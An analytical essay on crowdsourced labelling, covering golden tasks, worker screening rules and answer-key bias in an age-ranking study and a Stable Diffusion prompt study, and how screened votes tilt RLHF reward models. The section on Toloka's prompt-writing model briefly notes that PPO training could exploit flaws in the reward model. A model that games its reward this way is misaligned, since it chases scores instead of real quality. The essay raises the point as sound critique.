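Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, reused the released data under the name FaceAge and checked the whole ranking, not just the top. A Bradley-Terry ranking correctly ordered 79.0 per cent of pairs of photographs with different recorded ages. This is surprisingly low, because workers as accurate as the volunteers would have been right about 95 per cent of the time individually, and a ranking based on 55 judgements per photograph should have been more accurate still.

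Close pairs explain some of the shortfall, but not all of it. When Shejole and colleagues weighted each pair by its age gap, so that a 40-year gap counted 40 times as much as a one-year gap, accuracy rose to 87.2 per cent. If the ranking had been wrong only on the closest 21 per cent of pairs, those with gaps of up to about seven years, the weighted error would have been about 4 per cent. It was 12.8 per cent, so the ranking must also have misplaced many people who were much further apart in recorded age.

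One possible cause is careless workers who got past the checks. To look for unreliable workers without using golden tasks, Shejole and colleagues gave each worker a reliability b and estimated it together with the scores of the photographs:

```
chance of choosing i over j = 1 / (1 + e^(-b × (s_i - s_j)))
```

A reliability of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At 0 the worker clicks at random, and at −1 the worker tends to choose the wrong face. The method raised accuracy only from 79.0 to 79.2 per cent. When the researchers added enough artificial spammers to make up 44 per cent of the workforce, methods like this one remained much more accurate than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

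The tiny gain on the original data suggests that few random clickers remained, but the released data doesn't show whether the golden tasks or the rating filter was responsible, because there was no unscreened group for comparison. In a job about taste, the method could also give someone who consistently disagrees with the others the same low reliability as a careless worker.

Shejole and colleagues describe the golden tasks as a way of removing spammers. Pavlichenko and Ustalov mention only blocking spammers from further work. On Toloka, blocking did not delete their earlier answers, so some careless answers may still be in the data.

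### When the recorded age is wrong

Errors in the reference answers are another likely cause of the low accuracy. Pavlichenko and Ustalov noticed incorrect gender labels in the original collection but thought there were too few to affect their evaluation. Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons*, found the gender errors serious enough to relabel the photographs. They also report that many of the ages are wrong.

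To relabel the photographs, the researchers ran FairFace, a program that estimates age and gender from a face. They looked up the actors linked to each IMDb picture and used dates of birth from the public database Wikidata to work out how old each actor was when it was taken. They kept a photograph only if one of those ages fell within five years of the program's estimated range. This left 6,123 of the 9,150 photographs. Some of the other third may have been labelled correctly, because the researchers also dropped a photograph if they couldn't find a matching actor.

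Wrong age labels could also help explain the poor results within age bands. If a photograph labelled as a 12-year-old actually shows a woman of 50, careful workers will judge her older than every teenager. She will rise to the top of the youngest band, but the ranking will get almost no credit for placing her there because she is labelled as 12. The workers' correct answers would then be scored as errors.

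After balancing the relabelled photographs by gender, Ahnert and colleagues found that workers tended to see women as younger than men of the same age, though the effect on the ranking was small. Golden pairs with a 20-year gap would rarely detect such a bias. Suppose a worker sees every woman as three years younger than she is. If the woman in a golden pair is 21 years older than the man, the gap still looks like 18 years, and by Zhang and colleagues' curve the worker answers correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. When shown a man and a woman of the same age, the same worker picks the man as older about 75 per cent of the time.

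### Two hundred pairs on 83,000 pages

With three ordinary comparisons per page, the job needed about 83,400 pages. Each page also had one golden task, drawn from only 200 golden pairs, so each golden pair appeared about 400 times. Workers who share answers or run several accounts could therefore learn to recognise the golden pairs.

Reusing golden pairs also exposes more workers to the requester's mistakes. If no worker saw the same golden pair twice, each pair tested about one worker in ten. Suppose wrong ages reversed the expected answer for two of the 200 pairs. A worker who completed 20 pages would have a 19 per cent chance of seeing at least one of them and having a correct answer marked wrong. Pavlichenko and Ustalov do not describe checking the golden pairs by eye, which would have been quick for 200 pairs and would probably have caught the worst errors.

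The golden pairs did not need to be reused so heavily. The 9,150 photographs could form more than 18 million pairs with a recorded age gap of over 20 years, enough for a different golden pair on every page.

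## Comparing Stable Diffusion images, with DALL-E Mini as the wrong answer

After the age study, where the question had a known answer, Pavlichenko and Ustalov turned to a matter of taste. In *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them* (2022, revised 2023), they looked for words that make pictures from Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, more appealing. They again built golden tasks from pairs with a wide gap between the two sides. Because no record lists how appealing a picture is, they used pictures from a weaker generator, DALL-E Mini, as the wrong answers.

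### The search for better keywords

People who use image generators often add keywords such as "highly detailed" or "trending on artstation" to their descriptions. ArtStation is a website where professional artists show their work. The researchers collected the 100 most common keywords from prompts that users had typed on Stable Diffusion's chat server. The most common was "highly detailed", which appeared 6,062 times. They also chose 72 descriptions of things to draw, such as "An isolated apple tree". They used 60 to search for good keywords and kept 12 to test the result.

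Stable Diffusion produced four images for each pairing of a description with a set of keywords. A worker on Toloka saw the description without its keywords, with four images on the left and four on the right, and chose the more appealing set. Showing four images at a time reduces the effect of a single unusually good or bad one.

The Bradley-Terry model then ranked the keyword sets for each description from worst to best. According to Toloka's *Best Stable Diffusion prompts and how to find them*, each set's overall score was its average position across descriptions, so a higher score is better.

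There are about 10^30 ways to choose from 100 keywords, far too many to try, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, which builds new candidates from the best ones found so far. They wrote each keyword set as a string of 100 ones and zeros, with a one for every keyword included. The search began with an empty set and a set of the 15 most popular keywords. In each round, the program took the two sets with the best average rank and swapped a random stretch of digits between them. It then flipped each digit with a probability of 1 per cent. Workers judged pictures made with the new set, which joined the candidates.

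The search produced 56 sets, so ranks ran from 1 (worst) to 56 (best). The best set had an average rank of 43.6, compared with 14.25 for the 15 most popular keywords and 3.5 for no keywords. A set ranked at random would average 28.5. Copying the most popular keywords was therefore better than adding none, but worse than most of the sets the search found.

The best set had 13 keywords, eight of them from the popular 15. The other five were "colorful background", "high detail", "hyper realistic", "intricate sharp details" and "studio lighting". Swapping digits between the two starting sets could only rearrange the popular 15, so these five must have entered through random flips, which happened about once per new set. The workers' votes then determined whether the sets containing them became parents of later sets.

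The choice of workers therefore mattered more here than it would in a single survey. If the checks removed people who dislike glossy detail, glossy sets would score higher and the program would also breed more of them. Sets the excluded workers would have liked might never have existed, so counting the votes differently later could not reveal them.

### The entry test

Before they could earn money, workers had to pass a one-page qualification test by telling five sets of Stable Diffusion pictures from five sets of DALL-E Mini pictures. During the paid work, one page in five contained a golden task of the same kind. The researchers suspended anyone who finished a page in less than 15 seconds. They reported that 12,724 workers annotated 597,830 pairs, with 84 per cent accuracy on the golden tasks.

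The description of the test fits two designs. The page may have held five pairs, each with one set from each generator. This seems more likely, because the golden tasks resembled the test and the paid work used pairs. Or the page may have shown all ten sets together and asked the worker to pick out five. The chance of passing by guessing is quite different:

```
five separate pairs:      (1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 3.1%
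choosing five from ten:   1/252, or about 0.4%
```

If 10,000 people clicked at random, about 310 would pass the first version and 40 the second. Someone who clicked at random and took the five-pair test ten times, or once from each of ten accounts, would have a 27 per cent chance of passing at least once.

Either design keeps out most people who don't look at the pictures, and adds one page per worker. However, the test also measures whether a worker shares the researchers' view of the two generators. Someone who looks carefully and always prefers DALL-E Mini's pictures will fail the five-pair version, so she is less likely to get in than someone clicking at random.

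Workers who only occasionally disagree with the expected answer can also fail. A worker who prefers the Stable Diffusion set 95 per cent of the time has a 77 per cent chance of getting all five pairs right, and one who prefers it 75 per cent of the time has a 24 per cent chance.

### One mistake, or less than 80 per cent

In *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them*, Pavlichenko and Ustalov gave two accounts of how they treated workers who got golden tasks wrong. According to the main text, they suspended workers whose accuracy fell below 80 per cent, but according to the appendix, they disqualified anyone who made even one mistake.

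These rules have very different effects on honest workers. The table is based on three assumptions: the entry test had five pairs, a worker has the same chance of agreeing with the answer key each time, and one answer doesn't affect the next. The last column applies the 80 per cent rule once, after ten golden tasks. Checking more often would remove more workers.

| Chance of preferring the Stable Diffusion set | Passes the entry test | No mistakes in ten golden tasks | At least 80% right in ten golden tasks |
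|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random clicking) | 3.1% | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 23.7% | 5.6% | 52.6% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 93.0% |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | over 99.9% |

A worker who prefers Stable Diffusion 95 per cent of the time survives ten golden tasks under the one-mistake rule only 60 per cent of the time:

```
0.95^10 = 0.60
```

If each page held one pair, ten golden tasks would take 50 pages, close to the average of 47 pairs per worker. Of workers who agree with the answer key 19 times out of 20, two in five would be removed by then. If we also count the entry test, fewer than half of such applicants would still be working.

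The main strength of the one-mistake rule is that it removes random clickers quickly. One who passed the entry test would last for two golden tasks on average and submit about eight ordinary answers before the researchers removed him. Under Toloka's example of a 75 per cent pass mark, he could submit 72. If careless workers were common and new workers were easy to find, a researcher might reasonably accept losing many good workers.

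This reasoning works best when good workers are interchangeable, as accurate workers largely are in a job with right answers. In a job about taste, the replacements are more likely to share the tastes that the answer key rewards. Suppose everyone who applies plans to do 50 pages. Under the five-pair test and the one-mistake rule, people who prefer Stable Diffusion 95 per cent of the time would complete 62 per cent of those pages on average, and people who prefer it 75 per cent of the time would complete 9 per cent. If the two groups started out equal in size, the first would cast about seven times as many votes.

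### Which rule the researchers applied

The reported figures don't fit a strict one-mistake rule if each page held one pair. One page in five was golden, so 597,830 pairs would include roughly 119,600 golden answers. At 84 per cent accuracy, about 19,100 of those were wrong. Under the rule, the 12,724 workers could have made at most one mistake each, so accuracy would have been at least 89 per cent. If the 597,830 pairs exclude golden tasks, there were more golden answers and the mismatch is larger.

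One way to reconcile the figures is to assume that each page held more than one pair, as in the age study, where pages had four. With two pairs per page and one golden task on every fifth page, there would have been about 59,800 golden answers and 9,600 mistakes, which 12,724 workers could have made under a one-mistake rule. The appendix describes the pictures in a single comparison but doesn't state how many comparisons each page held.

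The 80 per cent rule may also have looked like a one-mistake rule to new workers. If the platform checked accuracy from the first golden task, a worker who missed any of the first four would drop to 75 per cent or less. The rule would allow a first mistake only from the fifth golden task onwards. The two accounts would then describe the same rule at different stages, and an average accuracy of 84 per cent would be possible.

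A third explanation is that disqualified workers may have been able to return. Toloka's *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models*, the public release of the study's code and data, includes a script that copied an existing pool of tasks in every round of the search. If a mistake removed a worker from only one pool, rather than the whole project, that worker could have come back in the next round and made another mistake. The one-mistake rule would then have been much more lenient than the calculations above suggest.

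The released script doesn't contain the quality rules. It takes the identification number of a pool that the researchers had already set up on Toloka. According to Toloka's programming documentation, copying a pool creates an empty one with the same parameters, so the rules were probably set in the original pool and carried over to each copy. It remains unclear which rule was used, although the 80 per cent version fits the reported accuracy more easily.

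### Too many comparisons

The number of comparisons is also hard to explain. For each description, the researchers' sampling formula grows with n, the number of keyword sets, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of n. With 56 sets and a factor of three, this gives

```
3 × 56 × log2(56) = about 976 comparisons per description
976 × 72 descriptions = about 70,000 comparisons
```

The reported total is 8.5 times as large. Golden tasks can't account for this, since they would add only about a quarter if each page held one pair.

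There are 1,540 ways to pair 56 keyword sets, which gives 110,880 distinct pairs across 72 descriptions. The figure of 597,830 "pairs" is more than five times that, so it must be the number of answers, including many repeated judgements of the same pictures.

The researchers may have shown each sampled pair to several people. If they applied the formula only to the 60 descriptions used in the search and collected ten answers per pair, they would have gathered about 585,000. Alternatively, they may have sampled new comparisons among all the existing sets every time a new one joined. Without the factor of three, and with one set joining at a time, this would give about 586,000 answers for 72 descriptions. Both estimates are within about 2 per cent of the reported total, so we can't tell from the total which explanation is right, or whether either is.

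Neither explanation for the gap between the formula and the total has been confirmed, but the released data could distinguish between them. Toloka lists a file that identifies the description, the two sets of pictures, the worker and the worker's choice for each comparison. If the researchers sampled once and collected ten answers per pair, each keyword set should appear about equally often. If they started again in every round, the two starting sets should appear more than 40 times as often as the last one. Counting the rows would also show whether the release contains all 597,830 answers.

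The answer affects how much evidence supports the ranking. Ten answers to each sampled pair would cover all 56 sets evenly. Repeated sampling would rank the empty set and the popular 15 very precisely, but leave the later sets, including many of the best ones, with far fewer votes.

### What 84 per cent can mean

In the golden tasks, which paired a set of Stable Diffusion images with a set from DALL-E Mini, workers chose the Stable Diffusion set, as the researchers expected, 84 per cent of the time and the DALL-E Mini set 16 per cent of the time. This accuracy figure doesn't cover the ordinary tasks, where Stable Diffusion made both sets and there was no correct answer.

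Carelessness could explain all of the misses. A random click is wrong half the time, so 32 per cent of golden answers would have to be random if workers always chose Stable Diffusion when they were paying attention. Few of these random clicks can have come from people who guessed from the start, because the entry test would have stopped most of them. But some workers may have studied the test page carefully and then rushed through the paid pages.

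Workers' real preferences could explain the misses just as well. The accuracy would be the same if every worker looked at every picture and preferred DALL-E Mini's set on 16 per cent of golden tasks. They might do so when Stable Diffusion had failed to match the description, or when they liked the odd, blurred look of the simpler model's pictures.

A mixture is more likely than either extreme. For example, 16 per cent of the answers could be random, producing half of the mistakes. The other half would then come from attentive workers who chose DALL-E Mini about one time in ten. Many other mixtures would also give 84 per cent, so we can't tell from that figure which is right.

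Random answers would narrow the gaps between keyword sets without favouring any of them, so the researchers would be right to remove careless workers. But if all of the misses were honest, removing the workers who made them could change which keyword set ranks first.

The figure also comes from workers who had already passed a similar test, so it overstates how often people in general would agree with the answer key. If half of all applicants preferred Stable Diffusion 95 per cent of the time and the other half 70 per cent of the time, the average would be 82.5 per cent. The five-pair test would remove most of the second group. If a one-mistake rule then removed workers over the next ten golden tasks, golden-task accuracy among those who had passed the test would be about 93 per cent, even if no worker had become more careful or changed their preferences.

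84 per cent is rather low by comparison. People who had just identified all five sets correctly then missed nearly one golden task in six. Either their attention dropped once they were being paid, or the golden tasks were less clear-cut than the test, or the rules removed fewer people than the appendix suggests.

### How safe the assumption was

The task had no answer key, so Pavlichenko and Ustalov used DALL-E Mini images as the wrong answers. DALL-E Mini was a simpler model, and they expected people to find its pictures less appealing. They could make as many golden tasks as they wanted from the same descriptions as the ordinary ones, so workers could not easily spot the golden tasks by their subject.

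Showing pictures in sets of four made it safer to treat DALL-E Mini as the wrong answer for most people. Suppose someone prefers a single Stable Diffusion picture to a single DALL-E Mini picture 80 per cent of the time. If they judge a set by the average appeal of its pictures, and that appeal follows a bell curve, they would choose the Stable Diffusion set about 95 per cent of the time. But averaging also makes people with the opposite taste choose DALL-E Mini more consistently. Someone who prefers single DALL-E Mini pictures 60 per cent of the time would choose its set about 69 per cent of the time.

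The 84 per cent accuracy of workers who had passed the test gives some support to the researchers' assumption that people would prefer Stable Diffusion's pictures to DALL-E Mini's. If the two sets had been about equally appealing, accuracy would probably have been much closer to 50 per cent. Most of these workers' answers fit the assumption, but the rules required each worker to agree with it nearly every time.

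A later comparison gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues evaluated 26 image generators for *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023), with at least five people rating each picture. They asked raters separately how well the picture matched its description, whether it looked like a real photograph, how aesthetically pleasing it was and how original. They then calculated each model's win rate, the chance that it outperforms another model chosen at random.

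| What the win rate covers | DALL-E Mini | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the description | 0.440 | 0.691 | 0.531 |
| Photorealism | 0.280 | 0.880 | 0.720 |
| Aesthetics | 0.787 | 0.667 | 0.197 |
| Originality | 0.730 | 0.640 | 0.310 |

DALL-E Mini did worse than both versions of Stable Diffusion on matching the description and on photorealism, but better on aesthetics and originality. Pavlichenko and Ustalov probably used Stable Diffusion 1.4, since version 1.5 came out after they first released their paper. They asked workers which set of images was more appealing. That is closest to the question about aesthetics, on which DALL-E Mini, which they treated as the wrong answer, did better than Stable Diffusion.

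DALL-E Mini's win rate of 0.787 doesn't prove that the answer key was backwards. It means the model outperformed about 79 per cent of the other models, not that 79 per cent of people preferred its pictures. Many models may have had similar average scores, so small differences in score could change a model's win rate a lot. The large gap between two closely related versions of Stable Diffusion suggests this happened. Raters also scored each picture from one to five instead of comparing two sets side by side. Lee and colleagues warned that opinions about aesthetics and originality may vary more than opinions about how well a picture matches its description, and avoided drawing strong conclusions from those ratings alone.

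Still, the results are a good reason not to treat every vote for DALL-E Mini as a mistake. They also suggest that workers' agreement with the answer key depended on how they understood "appealing". Workers who thought mainly about realism, or about fit with the on-screen description, would have passed more easily than those who responded to colour or strangeness.

Keywords also mattered. Lee and colleagues found that Promptist, which rewrites prompts to make the pictures more attractive, raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's aesthetics win rate from 0.667 to 0.883. Pavlichenko and Ustalov's appendix doesn't specify whether they made their golden Stable Diffusion pictures with good keywords or bare descriptions. With good keywords, the expected answer was probably clear to most people, but bare descriptions came close to last in the paper's own ranking of prompts.

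Stable Diffusion's clearest advantage over DALL-E Mini was realism, and several of the winning keywords ask for realism or detail. If the qualification test favoured workers who value realism, it could have helped those keywords. That bias is unlikely to explain the keywords' whole advantage, because pictures with no keywords had an average rank of only 3.5. The excluded workers could have reversed that result only if they were numerous and disliked what the keywords did to Stable Diffusion's pictures. The order of two similar keyword sets could change more easily, with only a modest change in the crowd. A reward model trained on these votes could learn the same bias towards realism.

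### A re-analysis that could test the answer key

The most useful records would be workers' answers on the golden pairs, grouped by worker and by pair. An analyst could use them to look for poorly chosen golden pairs and for workers whose wrong answers reflected a consistent taste.

Toloka lists no column for golden tasks or completion times in the released data. The golden tasks may still be identifiable, because a separate file links each set of Stable Diffusion pictures to the keywords that produced it. DALL-E Mini's pictures were not part of the keyword search, so any sets in the comparison file with no entry in the keyword file may be golden tasks. If there are no such sets, the test requires records that only the researchers or Toloka could supply.

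The ordinary answers can still provide indirect evidence. One option is CrowdBT, which estimates each worker's reliability along with the scores, like the method that Shejole and colleagues applied to the age data, but on a different scale. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), by Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, describes it as a standard method for crowds whose members vary in reliability. For a worker with reliability q, the model gives

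```
chance of choosing i over j = q × p_i / (p_i + p_j) + (1 - q) × p_j / (p_i + p_j)
```

A worker with q = 1 follows the shared ranking, one with q = 0.5 clicks at random, and one with q = 0 follows the ranking in reverse. If carelessness explains the 84 per cent, there should be a cluster of workers near 0.5. Workers gave an average of 47 answers each, which is enough to identify many but not all random clickers.

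However, a low q does not prove that a worker did the task badly. A worker who agrees with the others' preferences half the time could also end up near 0.5. Shejole and colleagues call workers who consistently reverse the shared ranking "adversarial". That label may suit someone who picks the younger face every time, but in an image preference task it could describe someone who dislikes what most people like.

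An analyst could use the file that links pictures to keywords to check whether workers with low reliability lean towards or away from particular keywords. Random clickers should choose sets with "hyper realistic" about as often as sets without it. If many of the supposedly unreliable workers consistently avoided that keyword, they were looking at the pictures and expressing a preference. One worker's 47 answers may be too few to show this, so the analyst might need to look for groups of workers with similar patterns.

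Position bias needs a separate check, because someone who always clicks left will also look unreliable. Bugakova and colleagues developed a model that treats each answer as a mixture of a judgement about the items and a response to irrelevant features, such as which side an item appears on. The released file records the left and right sets, so this model could separate many habitual left-clickers from people with unusual tastes.

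Researchers could also check whether the ranking of keyword sets is stable. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) introduces another version of the Bradley-Terry model with a quality score for each rater, and tests it by repeatedly resampling existing votes. A good method should produce nearly the same order each time. If the best keyword sets changed order between samples, small differences in their average rank would mean little. A stable order would not show that the answer key is unbiased, however, because every sample would come from the same screened crowd.

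None of these methods can recover the opinions of people who failed the entry test. That would require a new group of workers, admitted regardless of which generator they prefer. They could compare Stable Diffusion's sets with DALL-E Mini's, seeing each pair twice, many pages apart and with the sides swapped. Workers with a clear preference for either generator would mostly repeat their choices, while someone who always clicks left would contradict herself on every pair. A random clicker has a 1 in 32 chance of being consistent on five repeated pairs, the same as the chance of passing five pairs in the original test by guessing.

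## How screened labels shape a reward model

The keyword study used workers' votes to rank a fixed list of keyword sets. A reward model trained on votes scores outputs that no worker has seen, so a bias in the votes can spread well beyond the pairs that workers judged. Toloka trained such a model for a program that writes prompts for Stable Diffusion.

### Toloka's prompt-writing model

Toloka's *Improving Text-to-Image Models by Prompt Engineering with RLHF* describes a program that turns a plain description, such as "a cat", into a prompt by adding phrases such as "4k resolution" and "cinematic lighting". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model, then adjust a second model so that its outputs score higher.

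The second model was GPT-2 Large, which is small by current standards. Toloka collected real prompts from Stable Diffusion's chat servers and used an OpenAI model to extract a plain description from each. GPT-2 then learned to turn the descriptions back into prompts.

Next, GPT-2 wrote three new prompts for each description, and Toloka kept the original as a fourth. Stable Diffusion 1.5 made four pictures from each prompt. As in the keyword study, workers on Toloka's platform compared two sets of four pictures and chose the better-looking one. Toloka gathered 135,400 preferences for 3,919 prompts. Four prompts can form six pairs. If 3,919 is the number of descriptions, each pair received about six votes on average, or more if Toloka left some pairs out. If it counts all four prompts for each description, the average is at least 23.

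The reward model computes a score from the description and the prompt, without using the pictures. On votes that Toloka had held back from training, it predicted the worker's choice 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Toloka doesn't explain how it chose those votes. If other votes on the same pairs stayed in the training data, the model had an advantage it wouldn't have on new prompts.

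Toloka then trained GPT-2 against the reward model using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that changes a model in small steps towards higher scores. The predicted scores rose considerably, but Toloka warned that this didn't prove the prompts had improved, because PPO could exploit flaws in the reward model. Toloka showed sample pictures but didn't report any vote comparing pictures from before and after this training.

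Toloka doesn't mention a qualification test, golden tasks or a time limit for the 135,400 preferences, and refers readers to a guide on GitHub for the annotation process. The reward model's Hugging Face page has an empty description. Toloka may have reused the checks from the keyword study, since the two tasks looked almost identical, but neither page confirms it. People who download the model therefore can't tell from its page whose preferences it predicts or whose votes Toloka excluded.

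### Why 63 per cent may be close to the limit

Toloka considered 63 per cent good enough because people disagree on subjective tasks like this one. The argument is reasonable, and a calculation shows its limits.

Imagine a perfect predictor that knows exactly what share of workers prefers each set of pictures. It still has to name one winner per pair. If workers split 70–30, it names the set that 70 per cent prefer and is wrong about the other 30 per cent of votes. Its accuracy over many pairs is the average size of the majority:

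```
pairs that split 50–50, 60–40 and 79–21
best possible accuracy = (50 + 60 + 79) / 3 = 63%
```

A reward model with 63 per cent accuracy would be perfect on those three pairs but poor on pairs where nearly everyone agrees.

Toloka didn't publish how often its workers agreed with one another, which would have narrowed the possibilities. If a is the chance that two randomly chosen people pick the same picture, then

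```
a  ≤  best possible accuracy  ≤  (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2
```

The lower limit applies when every pair is either unanimous or split 50–50, and the upper limit when every pair splits in the same proportion. For the ceiling to be 63 per cent, two Toloka workers would have to agree between 53 and 63 per cent of the time.

Other researchers have measured agreement. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model on 136,892 comparisons of Stable Diffusion images. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) collected 798,090 choices between images from a wider range of generators, in a dataset called HPD v2. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trained a much larger reward model and ran it on both earlier test sets.

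| Test set | Two people agree | Range for the ceiling | The project's own reward model | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.3% | 65–78% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| HPD v2 | 78.1% | 78–87% | 83.3% | 85.4% |

On ImageReward's test set, HPSv3 beat the original reward model by less than two percentage points. The best result that Ma and colleagues list, 67.5 per cent for the 2024 model MPS, is only 2.4 points above the original. One would expect such small gains near a ceiling. The HPD v2 results are clearer because ten people ranked each group of test pictures. A single person's choices matched the group's averaged ranking 85.0 per cent of the time, so always naming the group's favourite would be about 85 per cent accurate, a level HPSv3 has reached.

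Xu and colleagues report that annotators agreed with each other 65.3 per cent of the time but with the annotators' majority choice only 53.9 per cent of the time. These figures conflict, because annotators should agree with their majority choice at least as often as they agree with one another, apart from chance variation in a small sample. Either the two figures come from different people or pairs, or one is wrong.

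The pictures explain at least part of the gap between the two datasets. In HPD v2, agreement ranged from 61.6 to 93.1 per cent depending on which two generators made the pictures, and it was lowest when the generators were of similar quality. Agreement on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 was 65.2 per cent, almost the same as in ImageReward. Toloka's pictures all came from one version of Stable Diffusion, so agreement of 63 per cent or less is plausible.

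Toloka's reward model was also limited because it took only the prompt as input. Stable Diffusion makes different pictures each time it runs, and a good prompt sometimes produces four poor ones. A worker would see the poor pictures and vote accordingly, but the model had no access to them. The highest accuracy it could reach was therefore probably lower than that of a model that takes pictures as input.

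The same reasoning explains how a reward model can beat people at predicting people. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, describe their reward model's performance as "superhuman". Someone who predicts other people's choices from her own taste will match them 58 per cent of the time on pairs that split 70–30, because

```
(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 58%
```

A reward model that has learned the majority's taste will match the majority's choices 70 per cent of the time, and it can do so without understanding pictures any better than a labeller does.

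### How a taste-based check tilts the scores

The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy depends on whose votes are in the data. A check that removes dissenters makes the remaining votes more uniform, which raises the ceiling and usually the reported accuracy. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A crowd contains two groups of equally careful workers. The larger group, 80 per cent of the crowd, gives the expected answer on each golden task with a probability of 0.98. The other 20 per cent have a different taste and give the expected answer with a probability of 0.85. The requester removes anyone who makes a mistake. After ten golden tasks, the shares of the original crowd still working are

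```
larger group:   0.80 × 0.98^10 = 65.4%
smaller group:  0.20 × 0.85^10 =  3.9%
```

The smaller group now makes up 5.7 per cent of the remaining workers (3.9 out of 69.3). No single check looked harsh, since even workers in the smaller group passed each one 85 per cent of the time.

These workers then judge an ordinary pair. The larger group chooses the left picture 60 per cent of the time, and the smaller group chooses it 10 per cent of the time:

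```
whole crowd:      (0.800 × 0.60) + (0.200 × 0.10) = 50%
after the checks: (0.943 × 0.60) + (0.057 × 0.10) = 57%
```

The original crowd was evenly split, but the screened crowd prefers the left picture 57–43. If the requester also uses the votes that workers cast before she removed them, the split is closer to even. If workers judge the same number of ordinary pairs before each golden task, the smaller group supplies 13 per cent of all votes and the split is 54–46.

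More votes would not bring the result back to 50–50. With 100 votes from the screened crowd, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the requester might suspect that the lead was due to chance. With 10,000 votes, the margin is about one point, and she would be confident in a preference that the original crowd didn't have. Random clicking only shrinks the gap between two pictures.

If the requester knew which taste group each worker belonged to, she could correct the imbalance by giving each remaining vote from the smaller group about four times the weight of a vote from the larger one. Requesters rarely have this information. The correction also assumes that workers who passed the checks have the same taste as those who failed, but those who passed are probably closest to the majority.

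A reward model trained on the 57–43 split scores the left picture 0.29 higher. Since it doesn't store a separate score for each picture, it will tend to base the difference on features it can detect. If the left picture was glossier, other glossy pictures may score higher too.

Reinforcement learning can then turn this small lead into a large one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which limits how far the new model can go in pursuit of high scores. If the original model was equally likely to make either picture, and training finds the best balance between score and penalty, then

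```
odds of making left rather than right = e^((s_left − s_right) / β)
```

where β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 1, the trained model makes the left picture 57 per cent of the time, in line with the votes. At β = 0.1, it does so 95 per cent of the time. Had the votes stayed at 50–50, the scores would be equal and neither picture would gain, whatever the value of β.

Toloka reports that low values worked best for the setting that controls the penalty's starting strength. It doesn't give the value, so the size of any such effect in its prompt-writing model is unknown.

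Testing the reward model on more votes from the same workers will not reveal the tilt. In the example, screening raises the best possible accuracy on this pair from 50 to 57 per cent, which looks like an improvement. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues describe the general problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained language models on judgements from workers at the labelling company Scale AI and used the same pool of workers to evaluate the results. They call this practice "perilous" because it shows that a model fits the workers' judgements but not that those judgements capture what matters.

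### How four projects chose their annotators

According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), developers commonly screen labellers on how often they agree with one another and with experts. The image projects above each applied some version of this. So did Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

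| Project | What screeners compared applicants with | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Researchers' rankings and sensitivity labels, among other criteria | 72.6% between screened labellers |
| ImageReward (2023) | Researchers' choices and the annotators' majority choice | 65.3% between annotators |
| HPD v2 (2023) | Quality checkers' rankings | 78.1% between annotators |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Professional artists' choices | 76.5% "convergence" |

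The three older projects are now dated. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was a recent model when Wu and colleagues built HPD v2, but by 2025 it scored −0.24 on Ma and colleagues' benchmark, where the leading generator scored 10.55. The older projects' methods still matter because later researchers build on their data. Ma and colleagues, for example, reused HPD v2's prompts and tested their own model on both 2023 test sets.

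ImageReward relied most heavily on the researchers' own judgement. Applicants studied instructions and examples, then took a test, and Xu and colleagues rejected those with low agreement scores. Quality inspectors checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones. For the reward model's test set, the researchers chose 466 prompts labelled by annotators who agreed with them more than other annotators did. They also ranked six image generators themselves and reported that the reward model produced the same ranking. That result shows the model learned the researchers' standard well, but it is weaker evidence of what other people like.

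Even the researchers agreed with one another on only 71.2 per cent of 778 sampled pairs. An applicant with taste typical of the team would therefore have disagreed with any one researcher on more than a quarter of the pairs.

Wu and colleagues had applicants rank 300 groups of pictures, and checkers compared the results with their own. There was no fixed pass mark, and an applicant who often differed from the checkers could still get the job by explaining her choices. The project hired 61 per cent of applicants. Asking for explanations is a sensible way to separate unusual taste from carelessness, because someone who clicked at random will struggle to say what she liked about a picture. But it favours people who are good at putting visual preferences into words, and the checkers still decided which explanations were adequate.

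Wu and colleagues ended up with only 50 labellers and seven checkers. Each group of training pictures was ranked by one person, so each labeller supplied on average about 2 per cent of the training data, or some 12,900 comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset may reflect the biases of these 57 people.

Ma and colleagues required applicants to match the answers of twenty professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs, drawn from 600 that the artists had labelled. Someone guessing would have a 0.6 per cent chance of passing. The artists reached 80 per cent "convergence", which the researchers don't define. If it means that a typical artist chose the majority's picture 80 per cent of the time, that artist would have only a 63 per cent chance of passing.

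Convergence may be a stricter measure than agreement between individual annotators. For HPD v2, Ma and colleagues reported 59.9 per cent convergence, whereas Wu and colleagues reported 78.1 per cent agreement. The rise to 76.5 per cent convergence in the new dataset therefore can't be compared with the other agreement figures in the table. It also doesn't prove that the entry test improved the annotators' work, since the pictures had changed too.

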